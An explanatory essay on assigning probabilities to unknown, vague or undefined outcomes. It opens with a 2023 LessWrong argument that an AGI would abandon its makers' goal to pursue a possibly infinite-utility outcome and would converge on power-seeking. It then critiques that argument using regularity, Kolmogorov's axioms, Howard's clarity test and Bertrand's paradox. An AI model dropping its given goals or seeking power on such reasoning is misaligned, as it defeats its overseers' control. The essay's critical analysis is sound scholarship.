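# Probabilities for unknown, valuable and poorly defined outcomes

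## An argument from an unknown outcome, and the concepts it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. Under the standard rule, the agent lists the possible outcomes, assigns each a probability and a value, and chooses the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. This works well for dice and insurance. It is harder to apply when someone tells the agent that there may be an outcome of enormous value but cannot say what the outcome is. It is then unclear whether the claim has a probability at all and, if it does, whether the agent has to act on it. The best-known precursor of this problem is Blaise Pascal's wager of 1670, about an infinitely good afterlife, though Pascal could describe the outcome.

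### The 2023 argument

A short modern version comes from the debate about the safety of artificial intelligence. Donatas Lučiūnas (2023), in *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible*, a post of 19 March on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that no goal can hold an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities). "Alignment" is the usual name for the project of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. In steps, the argument runs:

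1. Nobody can rule out the proposition "an outcome with infinite utility exists". It may be true, it may be false, and it may be unknowable.
2. The probability of that proposition is therefore greater than zero.
3. With an infinite payoff, the size of the probability makes no difference, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite. Actions that lead to the outcome dominate everything else the agent could do.
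4. An agent that comes across the proposition (Lučiūnas does not think this would be hard) will therefore pursue the infinite outcome over whatever goal its makers gave it. In the comments he added that such a machine would converge on seeking power, whatever goal it started with.

Lučiūnas takes the claim about dominance from "Pascal's mugging", a case in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff decides the choice. He cites two results about the limits of knowledge to support the claim that the proposition may be unknowable. Fitch's paradox of knowability is a proof that if every truth is knowable, every truth is already known. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is, roughly, that no consistent and mechanically listable set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove or refute every arithmetical statement.

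Neither result helps much here, because both concern statements that already have a clear meaning, and "an outcome with infinite utility exists" may not have one. "Unknowable" is also not a third option beside true and false, since a statement can be true even if no one can know that it is.

Lučiūnas ended by asking readers to find his mistake. In the reply most relevant to probability, a commenter objected that "P(‹undefined term›) is undefined", where P(A) is the probability of A, and that the rule that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 does not apply to an undefined quantity. The commenter said the proposition might be true, false or unknowable, "but it may also simply be nonsense".

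Lučiūnas asked for proof that "outcome with infinite utility" is nonsense, and wrote that if nobody can prove it, the outcome's probability is greater than 0 and less than 1. The commenter declined because "there's nothing here that can be proven wrong". Even if the burden of proof was on the commenter, Lučiūnas's reply has a gap. If nobody can show that the phrase is nonsense, then it may mean something, which is a claim about language. The argument requires a probability for a claim about the world, that the outcome exists.

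Another commenter compared "infinite value is possible" with "division by zero is possible", and thought it made no sense to give a probability to division by zero having a result, because the rules of arithmetic already exclude it. Lučiūnas answered that scientists do not dismiss the possibility of an infinite universe. This doesn't address the objection, because the size of the universe is different from the value an agent puts on it. But the comparison with division by zero is also a little hasty. 1/0 is undefined because it would have to be a number that gives 1 when multiplied by 0, and no such number exists. Anyone who wants to rule out "infinite utility" in the same way has to give a similar reason, which requires examining what utility is.

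### Outcomes, credences and utilities

When a die is rolled once, the *space of outcomes* is the set of all the ways the roll can turn out, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. An *event* is any subset of that space, so "even" is the event {2, 4, 6}. A *proposition* is what a meaningful declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. The proposition that the die lands even is true in exactly the outcomes 2, 4 and 6, so probability theorists can treat propositions and events as the same thing for most purposes.

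A *credence* is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Credences are probabilities when they obey three rules: the whole space gets 1, no event gets less than 0, and when two events cannot both happen, the credence that one or the other happens is the sum of their credences. An agent who follows these rules and has a credence of 1/6 in each face of a die has a credence of 1/2 that it lands even.

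*Utility* is the number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The *expected value* of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If a ticket brings a utility of 30 on a six and 0 on anything else, its expected value is

(1/6 × 30) + (5/6 × 0) = 5.

An agent that follows the expected-value rule will take the ticket over a certain 4 and refuse it for a certain 6.

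These definitions make the objection to Lučiūnas more exact. P is a function whose inputs are events. If a sentence picks out no set of outcomes, it is not an event, so P assigns it no probability, not even a very low one. Someone therefore has to say which outcomes would make the sentence true before anyone can infer from "nobody has ruled it out" that "its probability is above zero".

Utility raises a separate difficulty, because a utility function belongs to a particular agent. The claim "an outcome with infinite utility exists" is incomplete until someone says whose utility. A machine that values outcomes by the number of cups they contain might discover a better way to make cups, but it cannot discover an outcome with a value that its own function does not give. One participant in the thread similarly distinguished what is conceptually possible from what is possible by a given agent's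 own criteria, and thought that a very capable mind could be indifferent to infinite outcomes.

*Alignment is not intelligent*, a later LessWrong post whose author appears in it as "DL", answers this and restates the case without infinities. DL objects that his critic assumes all value is known. He argues that something might be valuable even though the agent's utility function does not yet include it, so an intelligent agent should sort things into valuable, not valuable and unknown. His test case is an agent that makes cups and knows that its goal will change to making paperclips at midnight on New Year's Eve. Its only available action is to start a paperclip factory, which begins production six hours after it is started. DL asks when the agent will start the factory.

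The critic answered that the agent is indifferent, since every starting time yields the same number of cups; if the program breaks ties at random, it will pick a random time. DL reported that ChatGPT and Gemini both chose six hours before midnight and Claude chose midnight, and took this as a sign that the critic's belief was questionable. This is weak evidence, because the question presupposes that the agent does start the factory, and a sensible-sounding time is the natural reply. As long as "the agent" means something that ranks options only by cups, the critic is right. DL's argument instead supports building or being a different kind of agent, one that already gives some weight to goals it may have later.

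A commenter under the original post suggested a more modest version of the argument. An agent might be able to represent high-value states whose values it does not yet know, and might plan to discover them. Such an agent would tend to gather power if its starting beliefs do not lean heavily towards nasty surprises. The commenter added that this would not hold for every agent, or even for every AGI. The commenter seems right that the argument holds only for some designs, depending mostly on these conditions.

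### Unknown, unconceived, vague, undefined

People use "we don't know what it is" to describe at least four different situations, and much of the disagreement in the thread comes from switching between them.

A claim is *unknown* when its meaning is clear but the agent does not know whether it is true. For example, the agent may not know whether a sealed envelope contains a cheque. The agent can list the possible contents, divide its credence among them, and then open the envelope to find out.

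A possibility is *unconceived* when the agent has not thought of it. A physician in 1348 could weigh bad air against an unlucky conjunction of planets as the cause of the plague, but could not weigh a bacterium carried by fleas, because nobody had thought of that hypothesis. The hypothesis was meaningful and true, but it was missing from the physician's space of outcomes.

A claim is *vague* when it has clear cases and borderline cases, or several acceptable readings. For example, a million grains of sand piled together make a heap, and one grain does not. For some numbers in between, a person could count every grain and still not know whether to call the pile a heap, and more facts about the sand would not help.

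A statement is *undefined* when nobody has given it a meaning that would make it true or false, and a quantity is undefined when the rules assign it no number. "There is a florp in the next room" is undefined if someone has just made up the word "florp" without saying what it means. Searching the room is useless until the inventor says what would count as finding one. In ordinary arithmetic, 1/0 is undefined.

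"An outcome of infinite utility" could fall under any of the four, depending on what the speaker means. If the speaker describes a particular outcome, such as an unending happy life, and names an agent whose utility function gives it infinite value, then it is merely unknown whether that outcome can happen. Lučiūnas's list of true, false and unknowable fits only this reading.

The unconceived reading appears in a short related post, *Orthogonality thesis seems wrong*. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence can have any goal. The post's argument against it is based on "unknown unknowns", since objective values may exist that nobody has discovered. A reader replied that the thesis concerns which goals an agent can have, and that an agent could ignore objective values even if they existed.

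The phrase is arguably vague, because "infinite" has more than one reading. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *On infinite ethics* gives an example, credited to Jacob Hilton. A man throws numbered tennis balls into a room, one each second, and you throw one out every two seconds. How many balls are left after infinite time? If you throw out the even-numbered balls, all the odd-numbered ones remain, but if you throw them out in order of arrival, ball *n* leaves at second 2*n*, so none remain. The rates are the same in both cases, so "infinite" alone doesn't determine how many balls are left.

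In standard utility theory the phrase is undefined, like 1/0, because utilities are real numbers and infinity is not a real number. A theorist can extend the theory to allow infinite values, but must then say how to add them. A participant in the 2023 thread illustrated the difficulty with an action that has a 99% chance of infinite good and a 0.001% chance of infinite harm. Its expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

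Whether a phrase describes something unknown or something undefined can depend on the facts. Two days after his first post, Lučiūnas published a follow-up, *God vs AI scientifically* (2023), in which the unknown prize is a "fundamental ought", a goal that by definition an agent should prefer to its given goal. A commenter imagined an AI whose utility function is defined as whatever function someone has written in a letter on Mount Everest. If the letter exists, the function is merely unknown, and the AI has a good reason to climb the mountain and read it. If there is no letter, the function is undefined, and no action has any expected value, not even zero.

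Lučiūnas had put an empty-set symbol in his decision table for the case where the fundamental ought does not exist, because without a scale there is nothing to measure. A reader pointed out that this makes the whole expected value undefined, since it is a sum and one of its terms is undefined. The table therefore gives no reason to prefer either action. Lučiūnas conceded in the thread that an agent should fall back on its given goal if the fundamental ought turned out not to exist, but he thought the agent would never do so, because the matter might be unknowable. This gets expected value wrong. The agent counts its given goal now, weighted by the probability it assigns to there being no fundamental ought, even if it never finds out whether one exists.

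### Outcome X

The follow-up post also contains the practical core of the problem: "Pursuing an unknown goal starts with finding it". A simpler case has the same feature without involving infinity. An agent can either do a task worth 10 or spend the same effort looking for "outcome X". Someone has told the agent only that X is enormously valuable.

If the agent had numbers, the choice would be simple. If X is worth 1,000,000 and the search has a 1 in 10,000 probability of securing it, the search has an expected value of 100 and is better than the task. If the probability is 1 in 1,000,000, the search has an expected value of 1 and the task is better. The agent has neither number, and it is unclear whether it could. "Enormously" is vague, and "outcome X" may name something definite that the informant knows and the agent does not, something nobody has yet conceived, or nothing.

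DL's illustration makes X look more ordinary than it is. A traveller finds a mysterious object and has to decide whether it is worth the space in the backpack. DL is right that the chance to learn what the object does can justify carrying it. But the traveller already knows what makes something useful on a journey, whereas an agent looking for X may have no standard for recognising it.

There are five main positions on what credence the agent should have that X exists. Some of them are compatible, since they partly concern different readings of "X".

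- The agent should give the claim some credence above zero, however small, because it should do so for every claim that it cannot rule out.
- The claim has no probability, not even zero, until somebody says what would make it true.
- The agent can give a credence to the claim that "X exists" means something, and then a further credence to its being true if it does.
- The agent should set aside some probability for a catch-all, the hypothesis that something is the case which none of its listed hypotheses covers, without treating X as a hypothesis in its own right.
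- The agent should hold a range of probabilities in place of a single number, or suspend judgement altogether.

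## The case for giving some probability to every claim not ruled out

Many philosophers think that a rational agent gives some credence, however small, to every claim it has not ruled out. They call this rule *regularity*. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) formulates it as the rule that a rational agent has a credence of 0 in a proposition only if the proposition is false in every possibility the agent leaves open. In *Staying Regular?*, the slides of a talk against the rule, the philosopher Alan Hájek lists Rudolf Carnap, Leonard Savage and David Lewis among its advocates. Lučiūnas relies on something like regularity when he moves from "nobody can rule it out" to "its probability is greater than zero".

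### Learning from a zero

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for changing a credence in the light of evidence. If H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. If P(H) is 0, the top of the fraction is 0, and the result is 0 for any evidence that had some probability of turning up.

Suppose an agent watches a coin being tossed repeatedly and wonders whether it is an ordinary coin or has two heads. If the agent starts with a credence of one in a million that it has two heads, 20 heads in a row raise this to slightly over 1/2, and 30 raise it to about 99.9%. If the agent starts at zero, the credence stays at zero however many heads come up. Lewis, in a passage that Easwaran quotes, said that such an agent "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions" whatever the evidence for them.

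The statistician Dennis Lindley advised reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, goes further and denies that 0 and 1 are probabilities. His case is easiest to see on a logarithmic scale of odds, where evidence adds up. A probability of 0.0001 is about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false adds 20 decibels, which brings the probability to about 0.01. A probability of 0 is at minus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can move an agent away from it. Yudkowsky's claim is too strong as mathematics, because the rules of probability assign 1 to the whole space of outcomes and 0 to a single toss landing both heads and tails. It amounts to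 Cromwell's rule if read as advice about ordinary beliefs.

### A bet that can lose and cannot win

The other main argument for regularity treats a credence as a price. An agent with a credence of 1/6 that a die will land six should think £1 a fair price for a ticket that pays £6 on a six, whether it is buying or selling. An agent with zero credence in a claim should likewise think it fair to give away a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. It would then lose £1 if the claim is true and gain nothing if it is false, so it would have accepted a bet that it cannot win and has not ruled out losing.

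Abner Shimony and John Kemeny published versions of this argument in 1955. According to *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), Shimony called the requirement to avoid such bets "coherence" and Kemeny called it "strict fairness", but "strict coherence" later became the common term. The usual "Dutch book" argument shows that an agent whose credences break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Strict coherence is a stricter requirement because the bets it rules out need not guarantee a loss.

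An agent's credences may also imply a probability of zero without including one. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), a post on the blog M-Phi, proves that someone can construct a set of bets of this kind whenever an agent's credences cannot be extended to a regular probability function. Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/2 that it will rain and also 1/2 that it will rain and be windy. Neither credence is zero, but together they imply that rain without wind has a probability of zero. The agent will sell for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it rains, and buy for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it rains and is windy. The two bets cancel out unless it rains without wind, in which case the agent loses £10.

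Easwaran rejects the argument's assumption about fair prices. He accepts that an agent should want to sell a ticket for more than the agent's credence times the stakes, and to buy it for less. At exactly that price the expected value is zero, and the agent can decline the trade because it might lose and cannot gain. The usual Dutch book argument works even with this change, because a bookmaker can make each price slightly more attractive to the agent and still guarantee it a loss.

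This reply works for a ticket that the agent gives away, but an agent with zero credence should still be glad to sell the ticket for a penny, even if the ticket pays £1 million. An agent with a credence of one in a billion would also sell at that price, because its expected loss is only a tenth of a penny, but it would refuse if the ticket paid £1 trillion. The agent with zero credence would sell whatever the stakes, which seems reckless for most claims. Easwaran is wary of judging credences by bets with extreme payoffs, which people may not evaluate by expected value alone. With moderate stakes, though, credences of zero and one in a billion hardly differ in practice. The argument from learning therefore seems better, because evidence can raise a credence of one in a billion but not a credence of zero.

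### A dart thrown at a line

A dart with an infinitely fine point lands at random on a line from 0 to 1, so that its probability of landing in any stretch is the length of that stretch. The probability that it lands exactly on 1/2 must be less than 1/10, because 1/2 lies inside a stretch of length 1/10. Shorter stretches also contain 1/2, so the probability must be less than 1/*n* for every positive whole number *n*, and the only real number that fits is 0. The same argument gives every point on the line a probability of 0, even though the dart has to land on one of them.

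Giving some points more probability than others doesn't help. At most 10 points can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most 100 can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so all the points with a positive probability can go in a single numbered list. The points on a line are *uncountable*, meaning that no numbered list contains them all, so some must have probability zero. Hájek concludes that regularity fails for any uncountable space as long as probabilities are real numbers.

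Lewis and Brian Skyrms replied that probabilities don't have to be real numbers. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson had constructed the *hyperreals*, a number system that includes *infinitesimals*, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Each point on the line could then have an infinitesimal probability. Hájek accepts that this works for the original dart, but imagines another dart thrown at a line of hyperreal numbers. Each point now lies inside stretches of every infinitesimal length, so its probability has to be 0 again. He describes an "arms race" in which the defenders of regularity add numbers and its critics add possibilities. He credits Alexander Pruss with proving that the critics can always win in anything resembling standard probability theory.

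Easwaran sets out Timothy Williamson's objection to infinitesimals, which uses two fair coins. Someone tosses coin A once a second forever, and starts doing the same with coin B one second later. Let *p* be the probability that B always lands heads. A's tosses form the same sort of sequence as B's, so the probability that A always lands heads is also *p*. But B's tosses happen at the same times as A's tosses after the first one, so *p* is also the probability that all of those later A tosses land heads. For A to land heads every time, its first toss must land heads too, which halves the probability. Therefore *p* = *p*/2, and *p* is 0 even if infinitesimals are allowed. A defender of regularity has to deny that these matching sequences all have the same probability. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* reports a related problem, which is that under regularity, merely shifting or rotating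 a set of outcomes can change its probability.

Easwaran would let the dart's landing on 1/2 have a probability of 0 and still count as possible, because an agent has a set of open possibilities as well as a set of probabilities. He also suggests treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. An agent can then learn that the dart hit 1/2 despite having given that outcome a probability of 0.

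These objections show that regularity has exceptions, but they do little to justify giving zero probability to "outcome X exists". The zeros in the dart case come from spreading credence evenly over infinitely many exact points. Pruss (2021) writes in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* that infinite runs of coin tosses and infinitely fine pointers do not come up in scientific practice, and he argues that ordinary probabilities can keep "enough" regularity for the cases that do. The dart case therefore doesn't justify giving zero probability to there being a cheque in a sealed envelope.

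### Which claims the rule covers

Regularity applies only to propositions already in the agent's space of outcomes, and it doesn't determine which propositions belong there. The physician of 1348 could have fully followed the rule by giving some credence to every cause of plague on his list, and still have given none to the bacterium because it wasn't on the list.

*Humility and Complexity* (Greco, 2025) gives a similar example. A poker player deciding whether to call a bet considers the hands an opponent could hold from a standard 52-card deck. The opponent might conceivably hold an "earl of quills", which is not in the standard deck, but the player's model leaves that card out. Greco thinks this amounts to giving it zero probability, because the probabilities in the model add up to 1 and leave nothing for "none of the above". A player who tried to include every coherent possibility could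 never finish the calculation. Greco therefore thinks that being open-minded is mostly being ready to change the model when something unexpected happens. This also weakens the argument from learning, which relied on the assumption that an agent changes its mind only by Bayes' theorem, because an agent that can rebuild its model can recover from having given a possibility zero probability.

Regularity therefore applies to outcome X only if "X exists" is in the space. Lučiūnas puts it there because nobody can show that it is impossible. But "I cannot show that it is impossible", "it is possible" and "it is meaningful" are three different claims.

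In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 as a prime number. Nobody could show that he was wrong until 1876, though the number could never have been prime, since it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. A mathematician in 1700 would still have been right to give Mersenne's claim some credence, because credence depends on what the agent has ruled out, and an agent may not have ruled out everything that is impossible.

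Hájek similarly distinguishes versions of regularity by the kind of possibility involved. If logical possibility were enough, an agent would have to give some credence to "Clinton is the number 17", which is logically possible but obviously false. He finds regularity most plausible when it concerns what the agent itself leaves open, but he rejects even that version. One reason is that an agent might rationally assign no credence, not even zero, to some open possibilities, such as its own free choices. If that is right, a credence that isn't zero may not be above zero either, and Lučiūnas needs it to be above zero.

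Nobody can show that there is no florp in the next room either, but only because nobody has said what a florp is. The mathematician in 1700, by contrast, knew that a pair of factors would refute Mersenne's claim. Neither argument for regularity gives a reason to assign the florp a positive probability. Bayes' theorem needs a value for P(E | H), and no evidence is more or less likely if there is a florp. An agent that gives away tickets on florps also risks nothing, because nobody could say when it has to pay.

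Even if X means something, regularity supports less than Lučiūnas wants. Greco mentions Hájek's argument that regularity causes problems for decision theory. If every coherent hypothesis gets some credence, so do hypotheses in which the agent faces gambles of infinite expected value whatever it does. All its options then have infinite or undefined expected value, so comparing expected values gives it no reason to pursue X over anything else.

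### Gödel, Fitch and unknowable truths

In a LessWrong thread on the orthogonality thesis, a poster argued that an agent without a known goal should prepare for any goal, and tried to show by logic that a rational goal may exist. The poster wrote that Gödel's and Fitch's results prove that some true statements may be unknowable, and that "Rational goal exists" may be one of them.

Gödel's theorem concerns what a particular set of axioms can prove. A stronger set may prove a statement that a weaker one leaves open, so the theorem doesn't show that the statement is unknowable in general.

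Fitch's proof does yield truths that nobody can know, but they are peculiar. Suppose that a room contains an even number of books and nobody knows it. Then this sentence is true: "The number of books is even, and nobody knows that it is." Nobody could know the whole sentence, because learning the first half would make the second half false, but anyone could learn the first half by counting the books.

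Neither result supports the poster's next step. A participant correctly replied that "some true statements are unknowable" does not imply that any particular statement may be true and unknowable, and that some statements have no clear meaning. Some whole numbers are prime, but this doesn't make it possible that 9 is prime. The poster conceded that not every statement qualifies, but thought that most do, and gave "aliens exist" as an example. That example works because people know roughly what an alien would be. It doesn't depend on Gödel's or Fitch's results, and those results can't supply the missing meaning of "rational goal" or "outcome of infinite utility".

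An agent that understands a claim and hasn't ruled it out has a good reason not to give it zero probability, because an agent that starts at zero can't learn by ordinary updating that the claim is true. For example, if an informant says that X is a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a dead chemist's notebooks, the agent should give this some credence, though perhaps very little. But regularity doesn't require the agent to give "X exists" any credence if the informant can't say anything about what X is.

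## The case that an undefined claim has no probability

Regularity gives no credence to the claim "there is a florp in the next room", because nobody has said what a florp is. A natural conclusion is that this claim has no probability, and that "X exists" has none either until somebody says what would make it true. The commenter under *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* who objected to doing mathematics on an undefined term held this view. The main argument for it comes from how mathematicians define probability.

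### The family of events

The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory its standard axioms in 1933. His definition has three parts:

- a set of outcomes, Ω;
- a family of events, F, each of which is a subset of Ω;
- a function, P, which gives every event in F a number from 0 to 1.

F must contain Ω. If F contains an event, it must also contain the event's opposite. If F contains every event in a list, even an infinite one, it must also contain the event that at least one of them happens. P obeys the same three rules as credences, except that its addition rule also covers infinite lists of events, as long as no two can happen together.

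F doesn't have to contain every subset of Ω. Suppose a casino announces only whether a die landed odd or even. A statistician could use an F with just four members: odd, even, the whole set and the empty set. Odd and even each have a probability of 1/2, but "the die landed on six" has no probability, because {6} is not in F. Having no probability is different from having a probability of 0, which would make it certain that the die landed on another face, or 1/2, which would make a six as likely as all the even numbers together. The statistician can give the claim a probability by adding {6} to F, with any value from 0 to 1/2.

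Nobody can repair the florp sentence this way, because nobody can say which subset of Ω to add. An agent that gives it a probability of 0 must give "there is no florp in the next room" a probability of 1, and so be certain of a sentence that is just as meaningless. Giving it a probability of 1/2, because there either is a florp or there isn't, is no better. The same reasoning would give 1/2 to "there is a red florp in the next room", and the agent would then have to be certain that if the room contains a florp, it contains a red one.

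Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, repeats the mathematician Terence Tao's caution that probability spaces are models of probabilistic concepts, not the concepts themselves. A sentence's absence from a model therefore doesn't prove that nobody could have a degree of belief in it. Swanson's own system assigns probabilities to sentences of a formal language instead of to sets. But even in that system, a sentence is true or false only once its symbols have an interpretation, and "florp" has none.

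### A set with no probability

"No probability" may sound like an evasive way of saying "zero", but mathematicians have a precedent for it. In 1905 Giuseppe Vitali described a set of points that has no length. The dart's probability of landing in a stretch of the line is the length of that stretch, so it has no probability of landing in Vitali's set. One version of the construction has four steps:

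1. Join the ends of the line to make a loop.
2. Sort the points into groups, putting two points in the same group if the distance between them is a fraction (one whole number divided by another).
3. Choose one point from each group, and let V be the set of chosen points.
4. For every fraction from 0 up to but not including 1, make a copy of V by shifting it that far around the loop.

The copies don't overlap, they cover the whole loop, and they can be put in a single numbered list, so their probabilities must add up to 1. They differ only in position, so they must all have the same probability. If that probability is 0, the total is 0, and if it is positive, the total is infinite, so V has no probability.

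V differs from a florp because, once someone has chosen the points in step 3, every point is either in V or not. But V is a counterexample to Lučiūnas's inference from "nobody can rule it out" to "its probability is greater than zero". Nobody can rule out that the dart will land in V, but no probability for this is consistent with the assumption that the dart favours no part of the line. An agent could avoid the problem only by giving up that assumption or by weakening the rule for adding up infinite lists.

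### Bets that nobody can settle

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined an agent's probability for a claim as the price the agent considers fair for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. A ticket needs conditions under which it pays, so on this definition an undefined claim has no probability. De Finetti also considered tickets with a third result, much as some logicians give certain sentences a third truth value. For example, a bookmaker refunds a bet on a horse if the race doesn't take place. But a refund needs conditions too, and nobody can say when a ticket on an undefined claim, such as one about florps, should be refunded.

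Suppose the informant offers a ticket on "X exists" and promises to pay if the informant ever judges that X exists. The agent can put a price on this ticket, but it is betting on the informant's opinion. It might give a probability of 0.1 to the informant one day announcing that X exists, and still have no credence about whether X exists.

The betting argument would rule out too many probabilities if it required that somebody could settle the bet. Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he died, and nobody will ever find out which. The claim that the number was even still seems to deserve a credence of about 1/2, because people know what would make a bet on it pay out.

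### The clarity test

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis (the use of decision theory on practical problems), had a test for whether a claim is well defined. He imagined a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past, present and future, including every instrument reading, but has no judgement of her own. A claim passes the *clarity test* if she could say whether it is true without asking what it means. In *Decision Analysis* (1988), Howard wrote that the test "makes sure we know what we are talking about".

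The claim about Caesar's hairs passes the test. "It will rain in London tomorrow" doesn't quite pass, because the clairvoyant would ask where in London and how much rain. She would have very little to ask about "The gauge at Heathrow Airport will collect at least 0.2 mm of rain between midnight and midnight."

If someone tells the clairvoyant that there is an outcome of enormous value, she will ask whom it is valuable to and how much counts as enormous. Suppose the answer is that the agent could bring about some outcome that its present utility function scores above 1,000,000. The clairvoyant could go through everything the agent might do and check the scores, so the claim now passes her test, even though nobody has any idea what the outcome is. People often know that something exists without being able to identify it. Euclid, for example, proved that there is a prime number larger than any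 yet written down. X is therefore a problem only if nobody can say what would count as X.

*Alignment is not intelligent* says that something might be valuable even though it is missing from the agent's utility function. Because the clairvoyant uses no judgement, she would have to ask by what standard it is valuable. She could look up the standard that this agent would adopt after a year of study. She could look up "the correct standard" only if there is a fact about which standard is correct, and philosophers disagree about whether there is.

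*What makes a probability question “well-defined”? (Part II)*, a LessWrong post, argues that a probability is a best guess from the available information, so nobody can refuse to give one because the information is insufficient. This seems at first to oppose the view that an undefined claim has no probability. In the post's example, someone will roll a die drawn from a bucket of dice of unknown shapes and sizes, and you have to guess the average result. If you refuse, something terrible will happen to you, and if you answer, someone will torture you for as many minutes as the square of your error. You would guess something like 4 and not a trillion, so you must have had some information.

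The threat works because the die will show a number, which the torturer can use to calculate your error. If the question were how many florps are in the bucket, no one could work out how long the torture should last. The post makes an exception for such questions, requiring an answer "at least assuming the event E is meaningful at all". The disagreement is therefore about questions in which the event is clear but the information doesn't determine a probability.

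### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known question of this kind in 1889. A triangle with three equal sides has its corners on a circle. If a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is drawn at random, how likely is it to be longer than one of the triangle's sides?

The obvious tool is the *principle of indifference*. As Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, quotes it from the economist John Maynard Keynes, alternatives have equal probabilities if there is no known reason for favouring one of them over another. Bertrand applied the principle in three ways:

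- **Endpoints.** Pick one end of the chord and turn the triangle so that a corner sits there. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side if its other end falls on the arc opposite. The probability is 1/3.
- **Distance from the centre.** Pick a radius and a point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer if the point is on the inner half. The probability is 1/2.
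- **Midpoints.** Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as a midpoint. The chord is longer if the point falls inside a circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. The physicist Edwin Jaynes disagreed. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he pictures the chords as long straws thrown onto a circle on the floor. The question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so he argues that if it has an answer, the answer can't depend on them.

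He first argues that a straw that crosses a small circle also crosses a larger circle around it, so the chords should follow the same pattern in both. His formula implies that the probability of a chord's midpoint lying within a fraction *s* of the radius from the centre is *s^q*, for some positive number *q*. The endpoint method doesn't fit this formula for any *q*, so it is ruled out. The distance method fits with *q* = 1 and the midpoint method with *q* = 2. Jaynes then moves the circle sideways, which gives the same straw a different midpoint, and the pattern stays the same only if *q* = 1. A chord is longer than a side when its midpoint is less than half the radius from the centre, so the probability is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, threw broom straws at a five-inch circle, and the 128 that crossed it matched the prediction closely.

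Drory shows that the same requirements can produce the other two answers. Suppose each straw pivots on a dart, and the experimenter throws the dart and then turns the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. If someone moves the circle, the dart marks the midpoint of a different chord. The pattern now stays the same only if the midpoints are spread evenly over the area, which gives 1/4. An experimenter who uses a spinner to choose a point on the circle and then a direction from it gets 1/3. Drory's objection seems right, because Jaynes added the straws to the question himself. His experiment confirmed how thrown straws behave, but it didn't establish what "at random" means.

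Jaynes also admitted that he could not see how to apply his method to some problems. In one of them, a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, and the question is how likely it is to be at least three-quarters wine. If every proportion of wine from 1/2 to 1 is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If instead every ratio of water to wine from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the answer is 1/3, because the ratio is 1/3 or less in mixtures that are at least three-quarters wine.

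More knowledge about circles would not answer Bertrand's question, so it is under-specified and not merely unknown. But the undefined part is "at random", and the event itself is clear. If a stranger has drawn a chord on a sheet of paper, the clairvoyant can say whether it is longer than a side of the triangle. An agent can also have a credence about this. If it thinks the stranger was equally likely to have used each of the three methods, its credence should be 13/36, or about 0.36, which is the average of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4. A commenter under the post about the bucket of dice wrote that a question is well defined if its premises and the axioms determine a single correct answer, and that people can still give estimates for other questions as long as they don't claim the estimates are correct.

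Defining X may still not determine its probability. The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to each alternative, so the result depends on how the alternatives are divided. If they are "X exists" and "X doesn't exist", the probability that X exists is 1/2. If they are "X doesn't exist", "X exists nearby" and "X exists far away", it is 2/3.

Even a seemingly harmless definition can change what the principle of indifference implies. Swanson considers a number *c*, about which an agent knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. His exact version of the principle implies nothing about where *c* lies. He then defines a second number, *d* = 1 − *c*. The agent now knows the same things about *c* and *d*, so *c* must be as likely to fall in the lowest tenth of the range as in the highest. With a different formula for *d*, the probability that *c* is below 1/3 must be 1/2. Swanson argues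 that the definition changes the problem, because there are now two numbers and no way to tell which was the original.

### Forecasts of general AI

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on the definition of AGI. Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts, has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one. On 26 July 2026, its list of questions showed a median date of 23 August 2028 for the weaker version and October 2032 for the stronger. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the stronger question, a single system has to meet all the criteria. One of them is reliably passing a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who can exchange text, images and audio with the system try to tell whether it is human.

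Question titles are a poor guide to what people are forecasting. Metaculus once titled the weaker question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A reader who went by that title would think forecasters now expect AGI in 2028.

A much stricter definition than either of these might require AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could pass a two-hour Turing test and still fall well short of that, so forecasters would probably give later dates.

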